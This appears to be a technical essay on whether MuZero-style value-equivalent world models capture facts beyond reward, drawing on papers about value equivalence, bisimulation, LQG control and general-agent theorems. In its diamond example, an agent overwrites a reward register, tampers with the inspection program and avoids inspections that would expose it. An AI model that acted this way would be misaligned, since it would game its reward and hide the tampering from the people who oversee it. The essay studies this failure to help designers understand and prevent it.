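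But the reward functions people write are often not generic. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, squares at equal distances from the exit have the same value. Red and blue versions of the same room also have the same value. Letcher and colleagues point out that adding a random amount to each state's reward breaks all such ties with probability 1. The room's colour would then affect the reward, so the model could no longer ignore it.

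When transitions are random, one reward function supplies too few equations to determine them. If each action can lead to at most N states, and those states are known, N − 1 generic reward functions are enough. For three states that means two, which matches the count by hand. Adding more policies and discount factors does not, in general, make one reward function sufficient. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments whose transitions remain ambiguous even given one reward function's Q-values for all policies and all discount factors. In their experiments on Four Rooms, they recovered nearly perfect models from agents trained on one reward function when movement was deterministic, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

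MuZero learns each game from a single reward function. These results show that correct values do not in general guarantee that a model's latents represent the world beyond reward, but they leave open whether MuZero's do.

### What MuZero's loss secures

So far the models have been exactly value equivalent. Whether MuZero's training leads to such a model is a separate question, and Grimm and colleagues gave a partly positive answer. For a simplified version of MuZero's loss, they derived an inequality of the form

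$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\right]\;\ge\;\left\lVert v_{\pi}-(\tilde{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi})^{K}v_{\pi}\right\rVert^{2}$$

where π is the agent's current policy, K the number of unrolled steps and C a positive constant. The right-hand side measures how much the true values change after K updates with the model. If they don't change at all, the model gives π its true value. A loss near zero therefore forces the model to be nearly right about the value of the current policy. The derivation assumes that errors in the value estimate are not concentrated in a few rarely visited states.

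The inequality covers one policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing value functions from earlier in training and requiring the model to predict those too. This gave a small but statistically significant improvement on 57 Atari games. The method still tests the model only on policies that the agent has followed.

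The inequality is also much less useful when outcomes are random. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Even the best prediction, 1/2, has an expected squared error of 1/4, so the left-hand side can't approach zero, and the model with the lowest loss may not have the smallest value error.

Grimm and colleagues noted in 2020 that MuZero predicts more than a single number for value. For Atari, it divides the possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each bin, as well as one for each action. If each of these probabilities counts as a function in 𝒱, the training tests the model on hundreds of functions, and they suggested that this may explain why MuZero did better than related algorithms. But the bin probabilities all describe future reward, so they are the same for a diamond and for a picture that always earns as much as a diamond. The action probabilities also derive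 from reward, so there is no systematic reason for them to differ either.

The theorems also take the states as given and concern only whether the transitions between them are right. MuZero has to learn its states as well, and Grimm and colleagues left open what value equivalence implies for learned states.

### A wrong model with a lower loss than the true one

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built two small environments in which a loss like MuZero's leads to the wrong model. This loss unrolls the model along recorded actions, as MuZero does, but includes only the reward errors.

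In one environment, the agent takes two steps. Whatever it does first, it arrives in state A or state C with equal probability. It can see which, and then it goes left or right:

| State after the first step | Reward for left | Reward for right | True probability | Probability in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent's situation is like having a diamond behind one of two doors and being able to look before choosing. In the wrong model, the agent always arrives in B, where either door gives half a diamond.

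Suppose the recorded actions are random. The true model draws A or C independently of which one occurred. Half the time it draws the wrong one and its reward prediction is off by 1, so its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so it is always off by 1/2 and its expected squared error is 1/4. The wrong model therefore has the lower expected loss no matter how much data there is.

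The policy that looks first and then chooses the correct door always gets a reward of 1, but its value under the wrong model is 1/2. The loss doesn't reflect this error because it is computed only on fixed sequences of actions, for which an average reward of 1/2 is correct.

This is worse for a designer than the room with painted walls. The colour there had no effect on reward, but here the reward depends entirely on the diamond's location, which the lowest-loss prediction still omits. The problem affects predicted states more than observed ones. Once the agent has arrived and can see the diamond, predicting the next reward requires knowing which door the diamond is behind, so a latent computed from that observation has to record it. MuZero's value term might raise the predicted value of the merged state, since its target comes from real play, but the predicted latent would still not record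 the diamond's location.

### A reward at the end of an invented history

Jiang's other environment is deterministic. The agent moves left or right H times and gets a reward at the end, which is 1 if its last move was left and 0 if it was right. The earlier moves have no effect.

In the wrong model, the state records every move the agent has made. The rewards are the same as in the real environment, except that going right every time earns 100. An agent that plans with this model will go right H times and receive nothing.

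If the recorded actions are random, the two models differ in their predictions only when every move is a right move, which has probability (1/2)^H. That is about one sequence in a million for 20 moves and one in 10¹⁵ for 50. Training on next states would correct the error at once, because the real environment has only one state at each stage and the wrong model predicts a different one after each history. Jiang adds that a latent-state model could create such a history even if the data covered every real state thoroughly.

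With unlimited data, the loss identifies the correct rewards in a deterministic environment, so the problem here is limited data. An agent that collects its own data is also better protected than the example suggests. Because the model predicts a reward of 100 for going right, the agent would go right every time and record a reward of 0, and the next round of training would correct the model. The danger is greater when the model learns from a fixed set of recordings, or when a designer attaches a new utility function to a finished model, since the old training would not have led the agent to try the plans that the new function favors.

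### Random models and the variance term

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) explained why losses of this kind favor the wrong model and proposed a correction. They call a loss calibrated if any model that minimises it also minimises the error that matters, here the error in the expected next value. They proved that the usual losses, including MuZero's, are uncalibrated when the model is stochastic.

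Let v̂ be the value of a next state drawn from the model, and v′ the value of the next state that really occurred. If the two draws are independent, the expected squared difference has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat v-v')^{2}\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat v]-\mathbb{E}[v']\right)^{2}+\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)+\mathrm{Var}(v')$$

The squared difference of the averages is the error that matters. The variance of v′ comes from the environment, so no model can change it, but the variance of v̂ depends on the model. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model's predictions vary less than reality does.

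Jiang's numbers fit this formula exactly, with rewards in place of values. Both models have the right average. The true model's loss is 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the wrong model's is 0 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/4.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting that estimate from the loss. An agent can draw repeatedly from its own model, but it usually can't do so from the environment, where it observes only one outcome at a time.

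In Jiang's example, subtracting the variance lowers the true model's loss to 1/4, which ties the two models. The correction removes the penalty for representing the coin flip but doesn't favor a model that represents it, because both models have the right averages. It repairs value equivalence for the function being predicted without narrowing the set of models that value equivalence allows.

MuZero uses the same loss to train its value estimates, and this causes a second error that remains even if the model is perfect. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and heads is worth 1 and tails 0. The model may draw heads when the real coin came up tails, and training then pulls the value of heads towards 0. Over many draws, both values end up at 1/2. Voelcker and colleagues found no simple correction, and recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately on real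 states.

They tested the correction on thousands of small random environments. It made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic, but it reduced value errors as randomness increased. In simulated robot tasks, it clearly helped a MuZero-style agent with a stochastic model control a humanoid body, and made less difference for a dog-like one. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) had traced the error in the value estimates to randomness in the environment, but the later analysis traces it to randomness in the model, which can cause the error even in a deterministic environment.

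The original MuZero avoids both errors because its dynamics function returns a single next latent. With one prediction, the variance of v̂ is zero, and the loss is lowest when the predicted latent's value equals the average value of the real next states. Voelcker and colleagues proved that such a latent exists even in random environments if values and transitions change smoothly and the states form one connected space. Values then vary without gaps, so some state has exactly the average value.

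This holds for average values one step ahead, and it doesn't solve the problem of the two doors. Jiang's wrong model is deterministic and predicts a single state with the right average reward for each action, but it can't represent a policy that waits to see where the diamond is.

Value equivalence makes the predicted latents a doubtful basis for any utility function other than reward. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to an empty room or to a room with a diamond that earns a reward of 2. A deterministic model could predict a room with a gold coin that earns 1, and its value would be exactly right because the average reward is 1. A utility function that counts diamonds would return 0 for this prediction, although the expected number of diamonds is 1/2.

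## The view that these latents only relocate reward prediction

On the sceptical view, moving the utility function from the reward signal to MuZero's latents changes where the agent computes its score but not what the score measures. The latents exist to predict reward, so a function that reads them can rely only on distinctions that matter for reward. A sceptic can accept that the latents may well encode every stone on a Go board, but only because the stones affect who wins.

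### The argument

1. Training constrains a latent only through the rewards, values and policies that the network predicts from it.
2. If two situations have the same future rewards whatever the agent does, they can share a latent without making any of these predictions wrong.
3. A utility function on latents gives the same score to any two situations that share a latent. So nothing guarantees that it can score the two situations differently, even if only one of them contains what the designer wants.

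Several authors have published parts of this argument, mostly while explaining why MuZero works well, but none of them assembles the whole.

The first premise follows from the form of MuZero's loss and is undisputed. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021), which studies MuZero and a related agent, notes that there is "no loss on the latent states", and *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) concludes that such models learn from a single scalar signal.

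Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) state the second premise most boldly in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of objective mismatch, the gap between what a model is trained for and what it is used for. They write that if the learned dynamics lead to accurate value estimates, the model "does not need to model the environment at all". Taken literally, this is too strong, because accurate values usually depend on tracking whatever affects reward. In the next sentence, they more carefully require only value equivalence.

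Bisimulation gives an exact test for when states can safely share a latent. Zhu describes bisimilar states as behaviourally indistinguishable. Jiang's definition requires all states in a group to have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. If a grouping meets this condition, an agent that uses one latent per group can still find the best policy.

### A diamond and an overwritten register

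This example shows when two states can share a latent. Suppose an agent's task is to keep a diamond in a room. A program writes 1 into a memory register if it detects the diamond, and the agent's reward at every step is the number in the register. The agent can wait, or it can inspect the room, which makes the program check again.

In state D the diamond is present, and both actions pay 1 and leave the agent in D. In state T the diamond is gone, but the agent has overwritten the register with a 1. Waiting in T pays 1 and changes nothing. Inspecting resets the register, pays 0 and leads to a state N that pays nothing for ever. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth

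$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

| Policy | Value of D | Value of T | Can D and T share a latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Always inspect | 10 | 0 | No |
| Any policy, if inspecting in T also pays 1 and stays in T | 10 | 10 | Yes |

If the model only has to be right about the policy of always waiting, it can merge D and T. It will predict a reward of 1 and a value of 10, which is correct for both. The agent loses no reward from the merge, because no policy can earn more than 10 and waiting earns 10 in both states.

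Occasional inspections would reveal the difference, since MuZero trains on whatever actions the agent took. But the training signal for separating the states may be weak. If D and T are equally common, the best single prediction for the reward from inspecting is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 each time. If the agent inspects on one step in a hundred, this adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error in predicted reward, and even less once the agent has learned to wait.

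A model that is correct for every policy can't give D and T the same latent, because their values under the policy of always inspecting are 10 and 0, and a shared latent would have only one value. So training on reward can force a model to record a fact about the world, such as whether an inspection would find the room empty.

Now suppose the agent has also tampered with the inspection program, so that inspecting in T gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in T. Every policy then has a return of 10 from either state. D and T pass Jiang's test as a single group, because each action gives a reward of 1 and stays within the group. More exploration, more data or a lower loss wouldn't help the model separate them. The diamond is now as irrelevant to reward as the colour of the walls, so value equivalence doesn't require the model to represent it.

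This last case matters most to the designer. A model that is accurate for every policy has to represent whether tampering has occurred only if some available action would expose it and reduce the agent's reward. The guarantee therefore fails for the most thorough tampering, which is also the hardest for people to detect by other means.

### When the reward says too little

States can also merge without tampering. Until an agent finds a reward, it has only zeros to predict, and a network that maps every state to the same latent can predict them perfectly.

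Researchers have studied this problem in methods that use bisimulation as a training signal. These methods train the distance between two latents to match the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the next states. Many compute this target only for the agent's current policy. If the agent always waits, the distance d between D and T must satisfy d = 0 + 0.9d, so it is 0. If the agent always inspects, D and N are 10 apart, so the distance between D and T is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

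*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) showed that one such method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, was especially prone to instability or collapse when rewards were mostly zero or constant. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proved that if the reward is always zero, the loss allows every state to have the same latent. Near-constant rewards can also cause problems, because experiences that look similar early in training can lead the encoder to treat different states as equivalent, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

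*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) prevents collapse by replacing the difference between actual rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. The predictions contain random error, and the paper proves that this error keeps the expected spread of the states above zero even where every reward is zero. But the proof relies on this error and not on anything in the states, so it doesn't ensure that states with a diamond end up apart from states without one.

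These results show what an uninformative reward leaves undetermined. They don't establish that MuZero's latents collapse, because its loss contains no term that pulls latents together.

### Separate latents with the same score

Suppose the model gives D and T separate latents because inspecting in T yields a reward of 0. A designer then fits a utility function to the reward the agent observes while waiting in each state. The fitted function assigns 1 to D, 1 to T and 0 to N, so it scores the overwritten register as highly as the diamond, even though the latents distinguish the two.

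Merging two states and scoring them alike are different failures. If D and T share a latent, no function of the latent can score them differently, and the only remedy is to train the model differently. If they have separate latents, some function scores D as 1 and T as 0, but observed reward gives the designer no reason to choose it. The designer needs other information, such as records from people who go into the room and check whether the diamond is there.

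Separate latents can even make the problem worse. An agent that plans with the fitted utility function will inspect freely in D, where inspections don't threaten its reward, and avoid inspections in T, where one would end its reward. The agent uses the model's distinction between a diamond and an overwritten register to protect the register. With merged latents, it couldn't tell when to avoid inspections.

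A designer might instead score each latent by the reward that the model predicts for inspecting. This gives 1 for D and 0 for T, as intended, without any new labels. But the score is still a reward prediction, for a different action, and it depends on the inspection being accurate. If the agent has tampered with the inspection program too, the score is 1 in both states.

Everitt and Hutter had already noted in 2016 that an agent never observes the true reward, so it has to learn its utility function from the observed one. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a stronger conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen et al.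 argue that "no observation can refute that", since the agent receives the same reward under either explanation. This result concerns learning goals, not latents, so it would apply even to an agent with a perfect model of the world.

The training data may also contain no tampering at all. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a toy problem in which the designer wants an apricot on a plate. During training, limits on the agent's actions ensure that it receives reward only when the apricot is there. Later the limits are lifted, and the agent can get reward more easily in other ways. The article predicts that an agent trained by standard methods would switch to these easier sources. In the diamond example, this would mean that the agent visits T only after training. The utility function would then be fitted without any data on T, and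 the score it gives T would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on agents that plan with learned models, gives a more hopeful account of what happens when desires are fitted to reward. A child learns early that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and later that certain brain signals predict the same rewards. The concept of eating candy already predicts them well, so no prediction error is left to make the concept of those brain signals desirable. On this account, an agent that learned about diamonds first might come to value diamonds and never desire a high number in the register.

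This protection works only while the two concepts make the same predictions. An agent that values diamonds would expect a reward of 0 in T. If it ended up there and received 1, training on the error would push it towards valuing T as well. It might avoid T for that reason, since T contains nothing it values. But the essay assumes a world model learned from observations, which would probably contain a concept of diamonds that the agent's desires could be based on. MuZero's training does not guarantee that its model has one.

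### The encoder sees the room

A defender of MuZero can reply that the encoder receives images, not only rewards. If D and T look different, they may well have different latents even though the loss doesn't require it. A network with random initial weights usually gives different outputs for different images, and no term in the loss penalizes the difference.

This is a good reply to the claim that the latents must lose the diamond. The penalty on large weights does favour simpler networks, but a large network may have capacity to spare, so training won't necessarily remove information the network doesn't need.

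The three-step argument does not depend on that claim, because it concerns only what training guarantees. Saying that the encoder may keep the difference concedes that training does not guarantee it, and whether trained networks do keep it is then an empirical question. The reply also applies only to latents that come from real observations, not to those that g produces during planning. Even if h gives D and T different latents, g can map both to the same next latent if they have the same future rewards.

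Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a standard that would settle the matter in the defender's favour. They call a latent world model faithful if two conditions hold once it has seen enough observations:

- Different states never share a latent.
- The predicted next latent is always the one that the encoder computes from the next real observation.

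MuZero's loss requires neither.

Experiments by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show that a high score is poor evidence of faithfulness. They tested three kinds of agent on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, and none was faithful. One of them, TD-MPC2, learns from reward, value and self-prediction, in which training pushes its predicted next latent towards the encoding of the next real observation. Although this gives it more guidance about its latents than MuZero gets, its predicted latents had almost no relation to the real ones when it learned the pendulum and pole-balancing tasks from images. When the researchers removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, performance on these two tasks fell sharply, which suggests that the removed networks had been making up for poor predictions.

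These tests used recordings of random actions, so some of the error may come from situations the trained agent rarely encounters. Wrong predictions also differ from merged states. But a designer who replaces MuZero's reward with a new utility function would lose the same kind of support, and could not infer from the agent's earlier success that its model was good enough to plan with.

### Every representation comes from some signal

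Another reply is that the sceptical argument proves too much, because every learned representation gets its content from some training signal. A model trained to predict images can merge two situations that will always produce the same images, so by the same reasoning its latents would be about images and not the world.

The parallel is real, but reward is usually a much coarser signal. If the reward program receives only the agent's observations, two situations with the same future observations also have the same future rewards, but many situations with the same future rewards look different. Predicting images would separate D from T at once if the camera showed an empty room in T, even if the agent had tampered with the inspection program. It would fail only if someone had also put up a permanent, perfect picture of the diamond. A reward function that gave every state its own number would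 also separate D from T, but designers rarely write one because they want reward to depend only on what matters to the task.

Training on reward also ties the latents to one task. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* says that value-equivalent models keep "Bellman-relevant statistics only". An agent with an exact belief state that knows how the world works can compute the best values for any reward defined on the world's hidden states, including one that the designer chooses later. Learned models only approximate this. The same paper notes that a latent can predict observations well and still omit something that affects reward, so training on images doesn't remove the problem entirely.

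Reward also differs from other signals because it is the one the designer thought might be wrong, which is why the designer moved the utility function to the latents. A model trained on images can provide an independent check, since its latents may represent an empty room while the reward register still reads 1. In MuZero the register's reading is the training target, so the fault that the new utility function is supposed to catch also shapes the latents it is computed from.

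## The view that predicting reward well forces a latent to track the world

Light from the diamond reaches a camera, and a program examines the image and writes 1 or 0 to the reward register. Opponents of the sceptic hold that a model can predict this number well after many different sequences of actions only if it represents the number's causes, most of which are ordinary facts about the world.

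### The argument from the causes of reward

Suppose the program detects the diamond only when the light is on. In the dark the reward is 0 whether or not the diamond is there, so a model that predicts only the current reward can use the same latent for both cases. But if the agent switches the light on, the reward will be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. A model that also predicts the reward after this action has to keep track of the diamond in the dark.

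The same reasoning applies to whatever affects the diamond. If the diamond sits on a shelf that the agent can shake, the model has to represent how close it is to the edge. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* argues more generally that an agent that reliably controls its utility despite disturbances must have learned how utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on through everything upstream.

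*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this view. Any agent with low regret (the amount by which it falls short of the best possible score) across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

The proof depends on these changes. If the diamond always lies under a blue lamp, the lamp predicts reward as well as the diamond does, and relying on the lamp fails only when someone moves one of them. An agent can make some of these changes itself by trying different actions. But MuZero trains in a single environment, and nobody disturbs the things it can't reach. A theorem about MuZero could assume only one environment, one reward, and accurate predictions. The clearest proof of this kind comes from control theory.

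### A cart with a hidden velocity

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a controller steers a system that it can't observe directly. The system is linear, meaning that each state variable at the next step is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the controls, plus noise. The cost is quadratic, so it consists of squares and products of these quantities, and the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

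$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t,\qquad c_t=x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t$$

Here x is the hidden state, u is the control, y is the sensor reading, c is the cost (which serves as a negative reward), and w and e are noise terms.

A controller that knows the matrices can act optimally by estimating the hidden state with a Kalman filter, a weighted sum of past readings and controls, and setting the control as a linear function of that estimate. Yi Tian, Kaiqing Zhang, Russ Tedrake and Suvrit Sra asked whether a learner that doesn't know the matrices could find a good estimate by predicting only costs, not the readings. Part I of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) covers tasks of fixed length whose rules may change from step to step. Part II (March 2026) covers tasks that go on indefinitely under fixed rules, and one of its two methods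 closely resembles MuZero.

For example, let p be a cart's distance from a target, v its velocity and u a push:

$$p_{t+1}=\tfrac12 p_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=\tfrac12 v_t+u_t,\qquad \text{cost}=p_t^2$$

The theory also requires a small penalty for pushing, but it doesn't affect what follows. The cost does not include velocity. A cart at p = 1 with v = 0 and a cart at p = 1 with v = 1 both have a cost of 1 now. One step later, if nobody pushes them, their positions are 0.5 and 1.5, and their costs are 0.25 and 2.25.

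A learner that predicts only the current cost could therefore ignore velocity, and more data wouldn't change this. Tian and colleagues make the general point that when the cost matrix Q doesn't have full rank, one-step costs lose information about the state that no later calculation can restore. Adding up two steps restores it here:

$$p^2+\left(\tfrac12 p+v\right)^2=1.25p^2+pv+v^2$$

This sum is zero only if both p and v are zero. Tian and colleagues call the general condition cost observability. It requires every nonzero state to produce a positive cost within a fixed number of steps when there is no noise or control.

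### Recovering the state from costs

The learner in Part II proceeds as follows:

1. It applies random controls drawn from a normal distribution and records the readings, controls and costs.
2. At each moment, it adds up the costs over as many steps as there are state variables (two for the cart) and subtracts the charge for the controls.
3. It fits these sums with a quadratic function of the recent history h, of the form hᵀNh plus a constant.
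4. It factors the fitted matrix as N = MᵀM and uses z = Mh as the latent.

This works because the Kalman estimate is itself a linear function of the history, M\*h, apart from a small error that shrinks as the history gets longer. The expected sum of costs is a quadratic function of that estimate, with the coefficients 1.25, 1 and 1 in the cart's case. If Q̄ is the matrix of these coefficients, then the regression recovers

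$$N=(M^{*})^{\top}\bar{Q}M^{*}$$

Cost observability guarantees that Q̄ has full rank, so every part of the estimate affects this product. But the factorisation is not unique. For any orthogonal matrix S (a rotation or reflection), (SM)ᵀ(SM) = MᵀM, so M and SM fit the costs equally well. In units where Q̄ is the identity matrix, the learner recovers the state estimate up to an orthogonal transformation. In the original units, the latent is an invertible linear mixture of position and velocity.

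For a designer, this is close to the best case. The latent encodes both the cart's position and its velocity, and a linear probe can separate them once someone has measured both at a few moments. But the costs don't determine the latent's coordinates, so two training runs may mix the variables differently, and the designer would have to fit a new probe for each.

This recovery requires more data than predicting observations does. At each step, observations would give the learner a vector of training targets, each a linear function of the history, whereas the cost is a single number that is quadratic in the history. If the history contains 20 numbers, the regression has to estimate 210 coefficients for their squares and products. Tian and colleagues prove that the learned controller's excess cost still falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the recording.

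The proof in Part II relies on several conditions, of which these four matter most:

| Condition | What it means for the cart |
|---|---|
| Stability | Without pushes or noise, it settles at the target |
| Controllability | Some series of pushes leads to any combination of position and velocity |
| Observability | Readings over several steps reveal both variables |
| Cost observability | Any nonzero position or velocity soon produces a cost |

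Part I doesn't need the third condition. It also handles incomplete controllability in the first few steps, when the random controls may not yet have moved the state in every direction and the learner therefore identifies the state's dynamics only in part. The learned controller can still be nearly optimal, because it needs only the directions that matter for control. So even in this setting, good control doesn't prove that the model is complete.

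### A variable that never affects cost

Suppose the temperature in the cart's room changes on its own and affects neither the cart nor the cost. The agent has a thermometer, so the history includes temperature readings. Temperature has a coefficient of zero in the sum of costs over any number of steps, so the regression gives the thermometer no weight. The learner chooses the number of latent dimensions by counting the eigenvalues of N that are clearly above zero. It finds two, and the latent does not include temperature.

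Cost observability amounts to assuming that every state variable eventually affects cost. It fails in the larger system because a cart at rest at the target has zero cost at any temperature. The theorem shows that one number per step is enough to recover all the variables that do affect cost. Part I makes the same distinction when comparing training signals, where predicting observations tends to recover every part of the state and predicting costs tends to recover the parts relevant to cost.

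### How different actions reveal the state

A MuZero-style network can use a nonlinear encoder, so its latent could be the sum of costs itself, 1.25p² + pv + v². This number perfectly predicts the total cost of an undisturbed cart, but it is the same for a cart with position 1 and velocity 1 as for its mirror image, with position −1 and velocity −1.

Predicting the effects of actions closes this gap. Two steps after a push u, the cart's position is ¼p + v + u. Its expected cost is the square of this, plus a constant for noise. Now subtract the expected cost after a push of −1 from the expected cost after a push of +1, and do the same for the cost three steps after the push:

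$$d_2=p+4v,\qquad d_3=\tfrac12 p+3v$$

These equations have a unique solution, v = d₃ − d₂/2 and p = d₂ − 4v. For the cart at (1, 1) the differences are 5 and 3.5, and for its mirror image they are −5 and −3.5. If the state is hidden, the same calculation gives the best estimates of p and v.

So any model that predicts these expected costs correctly must have a latent from which both estimates can be computed, even if a large neural network produces that latent. This is the strongest form of the argument from the causes of reward. It makes no assumption about how the model represents anything, because the predictions alone determine what the latent must contain. But the network might encode p and v in a complicated way, so the linear probe that works for Tian and colleagues' latents might fail here.

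### Where the MuZero-style method departs from MuZero

One method in Part II learns how latents change by fitting the next latent directly. The MuZero-style method instead predicts the next sum of costs from the history and the current control, then factors the result as before. This second factorisation has its own arbitrary rotation, which may not match the encoder's. Tian and colleagues call this mismatch coordinate misalignment, and it is a precise form of the earlier worry that h and g might encode the same fact differently.

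Suppose the cart starts at (1, 1) and, with no push, moves to (1.5, 0.5). If the dynamics function returns the mirror image (−1.5, −0.5) instead, the predicted cost is still right, because both states have the same sum of costs. The error appears after another step, when a push of 1 to the right leads to a sum of about 5.1 from the true state but about 1.6 from the mirror image.

MuZero unrolls its model for several steps, so its loss penalises errors of this kind. Tian and colleagues found that loss too hard to analyse. Their method instead trains on one step and then fits an alignment matrix, which rotates predicted latents to match the encodings of the next real history. MuZero's loss doesn't include this comparison. The proof therefore applies to a method closely related to MuZero that has extra information about its latents. That method also uses closed-form regression on data from random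 controls, whereas MuZero trains a neural network on its own play.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

LQG systems are a narrow class. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for almost any finite environment, but it assumes a much more versatile agent.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, with fixed transition probabilities and no built-in reward. The agent observes the state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest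 sequence.

The agent takes a goal as an input, and Richens and colleagues require that for every goal up to depth n,

$$P(\text{success})\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best policy})$$

The failure rate δ bounds the agent's regret. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

A researcher can estimate a transition probability from such an agent by giving it a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot arm lifts a diamond on 30 per cent of attempts, but the researcher doesn't know this figure. The researcher asks the agent to make ten attempts and get either at most r successes or more than r. The agent must choose between these two goals at the start, and its first action shows which it chose.

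| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal agent switches at r = 3, from which the researcher infers a probability of roughly 3 in 10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at r = 2, since 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62, and this would blur the estimate. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the researcher obtains an approximate model of the whole environment. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

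$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.09 at a depth of 101 and 0.03 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about transitions if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability itself.

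Short-sighted agents contain much less information about their environment. If every goal must be met immediately after the first action, an optimal agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. It makes the same choice when two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as when they have 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent puts no useful bound on any transition probability.

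They also tested the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not apply, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are rarely competent at everything.

### Hidden states and random choices

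The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that act randomly, the failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that answered every either-or goal by tossing a coin would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as 1/√n. Cifuentes also showed that for deterministic agents, simpler goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, as (log n)/n.

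The result for hidden states looks paradoxical, since it holds even if every state gives the agent the same observation. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit. After its first choice, an agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, so it only has to know which outcome is more likely.

The goals also refer to the true states, which the agent can't see, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not have to know any transition probabilities. This limits how far the theorem bears on the question about MuZero, because an observed reward is a goal about observations. Someone who could check the room might set the agent the goal of keeping a real diamond there, but MuZero's training data contain only the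 register's readings.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, analysed agents that have only observations to go on. Here a test is a sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as seeing a diamond three steps later, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will occur. Low average regret limits how often it can bet wrongly. If the outcome has a probability of 0.75 and the agent's regret on that bet is 0.1, it can choose the wrong side at most 15 per cent of the time. Its memory must therefore distinguish histories that call for different bets. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must tell two internal states apart if its goals never test the difference.

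### Criticism of the general-agent theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent meets the 2025 theorem's condition at every depth. They prove that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the policy exceeds that rate on some goal. For example, if an agent performs a step at 99 per cent of the best possible success rate and must repeat it 100 times, it will succeed only 37 per cent as often as the best policy.

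This objection undermines the idea that a capable agent has a uniformly accurate model. According to Lu and colleagues, agents in complex environments often succeed with a "completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". But the objection doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals.

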